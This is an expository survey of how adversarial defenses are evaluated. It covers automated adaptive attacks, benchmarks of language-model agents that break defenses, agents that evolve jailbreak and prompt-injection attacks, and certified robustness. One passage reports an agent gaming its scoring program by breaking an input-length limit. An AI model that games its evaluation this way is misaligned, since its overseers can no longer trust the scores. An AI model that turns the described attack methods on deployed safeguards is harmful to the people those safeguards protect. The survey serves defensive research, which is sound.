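Designers gain little from attacking their own defenses thoroughly, so one proposal is to have a program attack them instead. A program has no stake in the result, and running it costs much less than paying an expert for a few weeks.

### Searching for an attack automatically

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work. They had noticed that experts build most adaptive attacks from the same pieces, which they sorted into three groups:

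- attack algorithms and their settings, such as the number of steps and whether to use EOT
- changes that make the network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA to it
- loss functions, including the logit-matching loss that broke The Odds are Odd

Their tool first alters the network. It tries BPDA in every possible place, then tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size, and keeps the version on which a standard attack works best. It uses this altered network only to find adversarial examples, which must then fool the original defense.

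The tool then searches for a good combination of algorithm, settings and loss. It tries many candidates on a few images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. If it starts with 64 candidates and 100 images, it tests 64 attacks on 100 images, 16 on 200 and four on 400. That takes 11,200 attempts, compared with 25,600 for testing all 64 on 400 images. After choosing the best attack, the tool looks for a second one that works on the images where the first failed.

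On ten of 24 defenses, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better.

This only partly contradicts the 2020 claim. Yao and colleagues agree that no automated method could invent a new kind of attack, and an expert still has to add each new piece to the library. But Tramèr and colleagues had broken thirteen defenses using only techniques already in the literature. A search over known techniques should help most with defenses that can be broken this way. ME-Net, for example, lost much of its remaining robustness when the attackers combined BPDA with EOT, and the tool can try that combination automatically.

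### Language models as attackers

An agent based on a language model could in principle read a defense's code and write whatever attack is needed to test it. Carlini and four colleagues built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench*, published in March 2025, to measure how well agents do this.

The researchers started with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to a large preprint server in ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to about 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and a language model cut those to 1,652 that might propose a defense. The researchers then dropped papers without a link to code and checked the rest by hand, which left 211 defenses that differed enough from one another to include. They got only 46 of these to run. Some papers contained several defenses or had more than one implementation, so the benchmark has 51 real implementations. It also has 24 simplified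 ones from a self-study course, with short code that is easy to analyse.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones. The first two rows below are from the March version, and the last two are from the version presented at ICML in July 2025.

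| Attacker | Simplified defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

(The March version is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The text gives six of the 51 real defenses, while a caption gives nine.)

Meeting the benchmark's definition of success is different from refuting a published claim. A defense with 85% ordinary accuracy and an honest claim of 40% under attack would count as broken, while one whose accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 70% to 45% would not. The benchmark's designers also warn that they may have run some defenses with poor settings, so a successful attack does not prove that the original defense fails.

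Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on real defenses were mostly failures of programming. The agent had to complete four steps in order:

| Step | Defenses, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense as a single function from image to answer | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack it with many steps | 11 |

Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before the attack began. None of the models tested in March broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. When a defense masked its gradients, the agents never found the right fix. They did not do significantly better even when the researchers gave them the published paper that had broken the defense.

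The agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. Agents have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so the 37% is probably too low for agents in 2026.

Other studies have tested AI agents against language-model defenses. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants read the code of three defenses against prompt injection, including Data Sentinel and MELON, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. Attack success rose by up to 50–60%.

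*Claudini* (2026) had AI agents improve the general algorithms that researchers use to attack language models, rather than attack a single defense. Each agent started with more than 30 published algorithms and a scoring program, then repeatedly proposed a change, programmed it and checked the score. The best new algorithm succeeded every time against a large model that its developers had hardened against prompt injection, while the best existing algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after careful tuning. The paper concludes that attack research by AI agents should be the "minimum bar" for testing a defense.

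This proposal seems reasonable as a minimum, since it is much stronger than the fixed lists of prompts that many designers use. It would also catch designers who run a good attack with poor settings, because much of the agents' progress came from tuning. However, an agent can exploit the scoring program. One did so when it ran out of real improvements, for example by breaking the limit on input length. Its score improved, but its attacks did no better on new targets. A designer who lets an agent run unattended could mistake this for a thorough test.

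### What a failed automated attack proves

Anyone can check an agent's successful attack on a defense, regardless of how the agent found it. But to interpret a failed attack, the reader needs to know how often the agent would have succeeded against a bad defense.

Take 100 published defenses, and suppose that 80 of them are bad, as in the earlier invented example. An attacker that breaks 37% of the bad ones catches about 30. That is a useful service for a few hundred dollars, but it leaves 50 bad defenses and 20 good ones, so about 71% of the survivors are still bad. An attacker that broke 95% of the bad ones would leave four, or 17% of the survivors. A designer who reports that an agent failed should therefore also report how the same agent does on defenses that are known to be weak. (The binarization test provides similar evidence for a single attack.)

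Trying several agents is of limited help, because different agents can arrive at the same idea. In the *Claudini* experiments, the two best agents did so independently, using models from different companies. Agents also did much worse when they started with only one earlier attack instead of the library, even though they could search the internet. An agent is therefore most likely to fail against a new type of defense, which is where designers most need a good test. *Claudini* describes its agents' results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

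According to Nasr and colleagues, people still find most of the best attacks in ordinary computer security, with help from automated tools. The exceptions are attacks that amount to a simple search, such as guessing passwords. Attacks on image classifiers were another exception, but attacks on language models have so far been more like those in ordinary security. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence that a defense works for a language model than for an image classifier.

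Programs can also check for warning signs before any attack runs. Talluri reports that the gradient masking check in his AUTO-ART framework was correct for 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure reflects false alarms but not how many masked defenses the check missed, which a designer needs to know when a defense passes.

### Independent attackers before publication

Conferences could have someone other than the designers attack a defense before publishing it. This would directly address the conflict of interest in designers testing their own defenses, and the designers could still correct or narrow their claims. Attackers and designers can often agree on the facts, as Tramèr and colleagues found with twelve of the thirteen defenses they examined.

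Commercial models already get some independent testing of this kind. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. FAR.AI found ways to do this for less than $300 with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak (one that works for many different requests) below an estimated $14,000. These tests cover finished products with several layers of protection, so they don't show which layers work.

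The main objection is the amount of work. Carlini's estimate of submissions implies 150 to 300 defense papers in one round of the three big machine-learning conferences. At two weeks per paper, one person would need six to twelve years to attack them all. Testing only the papers that reviewers want to accept would take much less time, and an agent could remove the easy cases first.

Independent attackers also need an incentive to test defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* points out that researchers usually don't consider breaking a single defense worth publishing. Attack papers therefore tend to cover eight to thirteen defenses at once, so years may pass before a particular defense is independently tested. A conference that wanted independent attackers would have to pay them or publish short reports on single defenses, including those that survive.

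### Prizes and open contests

A prize pays attackers for breaking a defense even when the result would not be enough for a paper. It can also attract many people with different ideas, which helped human attackers outperform the automated search in the competition that Nasr and colleagues used.

A contest meant to test a white-box claim has to give attackers the defense's code and parameters, and enough time to study them. The image denoiser that Uesato and colleagues broke in 2018 had won a contest whose attackers did not know how it worked, so its unfamiliarity helped it win.

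An unclaimed prize for breaking a defense is weak evidence that the defense is robust. An expert who expects to spend a month on an attack, with a one-in-four chance of success, has no financial reason to pursue a prize worth less than four months' pay. Small prizes therefore mostly attract beginners, people who enjoy the problem, and people who already have an attack ready. Organisers also have to reward unexpected attacks, or the contest will test only for the weaknesses they thought of.

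### Code that other people can run

Many defense designers now release their code, but *AutoAdvExBench* reports that most of the code it tried did not run after a few hours of work. It does not suggest that the defense papers are wrong. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the code or training the model.

Conferences could therefore ask for code that runs, along with the trained model and a record of the exact software the code needs. A reviewer could check the submission in minutes by running the defense on ten images and comparing its outputs with a list the designers supply. Having working code and the trained model would also help automated attackers.

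The objection to releasing working code is that it takes the designers time and brings them little in return. Software also goes out of date, so somebody has to maintain the code or preserve the old environment. Working code makes the next evaluation easier, but it doesn't make the designers' own evaluation correct.

### Narrower claims

Designers could also make narrower claims about their defenses. "Robust at 8/255" is a claim about every possible attack, but the evidence for it usually comes from only a few. A narrower claim would state which attacks the designers tried, how they computed the gradients, how many random draws they averaged and how many attempts they allowed. For DiffPure, changing these details lowered the measured robust accuracy from 71% to less than 17%.

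Cascade adversarial training is a good precedent for narrow claims. Its designers claimed only 16% accuracy under attack, and that claim held up. FAR.AI's jailbreak prices are similarly narrow. If "nobody jailbroke this model for less than $14,000" refers to a stated set of tests, it remains true even if somebody later does it for $500.

Reviewers may not reward narrow claims, as Carlini has complained, and no single designer can change that. A claim can also be too narrow to be useful, since almost any defense stops some attack. Narrow claims help only if designers still test them with the strongest attack they can find.

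### Registers and corrections

A public register of broken defenses would make it harder to repeat a refuted figure, as Sabre's designers did. By 2025, according to *AutoAdvExBench*, later studies had shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses were ineffective. Anyone checking a particular defense had to know which of those studies to read.

Researchers have tried registers before, but RobustML didn't stop people from citing refuted results, and RobustBench leaves out many of the defenses that are hardest to test. A register would probably have more effect if conferences required designers to check it, just as they already require a list of references.

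The register could also be wrong, since it would have included the first, faulty attack on Ensemble everything everywhere. To guard against this, it could store the altered images with the result. Anyone could then measure the changes and run the defense on the images without understanding the attack. A randomised defense would need repeated runs under a stated scoring rule, and a text defense would need a clear definition of a harmful answer.

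Correcting the papers themselves would reach readers who never consult a register. Zhang's team showed that a correction can be quick. Preprints are easy to replace, but conference proceedings usually keep the original version. Designers may refuse to correct a claim, or dispute the attack in good faith, as Fort did. A conference could link the paper to the re-evaluation and the designers' reply, which would avoid having to rule on every dispute.

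### Randomised smoothing

All of these reforms still depend on attacks, whereas certified robustness replaces the attack with a proof. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which works with almost any network because it uses only the network's outputs.

The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the class that the network predicts most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ a lower bound on the winning class's share of the predictions, and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The answer then stays the same for every change to the image with an ℓ2 size below

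r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The guarantee works because the clouds of noisy copies before and after a small change to the image overlap heavily, so no network can classify them very differently on average. If the attacker changes the image by a distance d, the winner's share cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), and the runner-up's cannot rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ). The radius r is the distance at which these two bounds meet.

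With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16:

| Size of the change (ℓ2) | Winner's share, at least | Runner-up's share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 63% | 37% |
| 1.16 | 50% | 50% |

The defender has to estimate the shares from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of error and all the copies agree, the defender needs about 690 copies to establish that p₁ is at least 0.99. Even if 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would rise only to about 1.9. More noise also enlarges the radius, but it makes the images harder to classify.

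If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers changes of only about 5/255 per value. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, so the certificate does not cover all of it. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than 1/255 per value.

### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

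Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that people infer too much from robustness certificates. A certificate gives a distance from the input within which the model's answer does not change. It doesn't show that the answer is right, or that nobody has already altered the image. An adversarial example can also have a certificate if it lies far enough inside the region the model assigns to the wrong class.

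They illustrate this with a classifier that has learned nothing and gives every image the same answer with a 75% share. With σ = 0.5 and a runner-up at 25%, the formula still certifies every image to a radius of 0.34.

This is a fair warning about deployed systems but a weaker criticism of research papers, which normally count a certificate only when the answer is correct, so the useless classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Even in deployment, a certificate gives some information. If the attacker can change an image by at most 0.5 and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 1.16, then the original lies within that radius, so the attack did not change the model's answer. But real attackers don't have to stay within 0.5, and a larger change may produce an image that the model misclassifies with a large certified radius.

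Attackers can also make changes that the certificate doesn't cover. Rotating a photograph slightly preserves its content but changes many pixel values at once, so the ℓ2 distance from the original can be far larger than the certified radius. The guarantee still holds, but only for changes within that radius.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Restricting access makes little difference under a white-box threat model, since attackers who have the model can compute the certificates themselves. It matters more for a service that keeps its model secret and returns a certificate with each answer.

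They also consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. They accept that certificates improve security somewhat, but fear that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. The paper offers no data on whether users behave this way. The reply seems right for researchers who compare defenses, because no later attack can lower a certified radius, even a small one.

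A certified guarantee holds only if the proof and the program are both correct. According to Talluri, SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established neural network verifiers. Similarly, privacy researchers found attacks that exploited the rounding of numbers in programs whose guarantees were sound in theory. Cullen and colleagues therefore want certification code to be open to audit, and they suggest following the example of OpenDP, a shared privacy library whose contributors check both the code and the proofs.

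Certificates don't transfer easily to language models. Researchers have certified some text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but an attacker who wants a harmful answer can write an entirely new request, which no radius around the original text covers.
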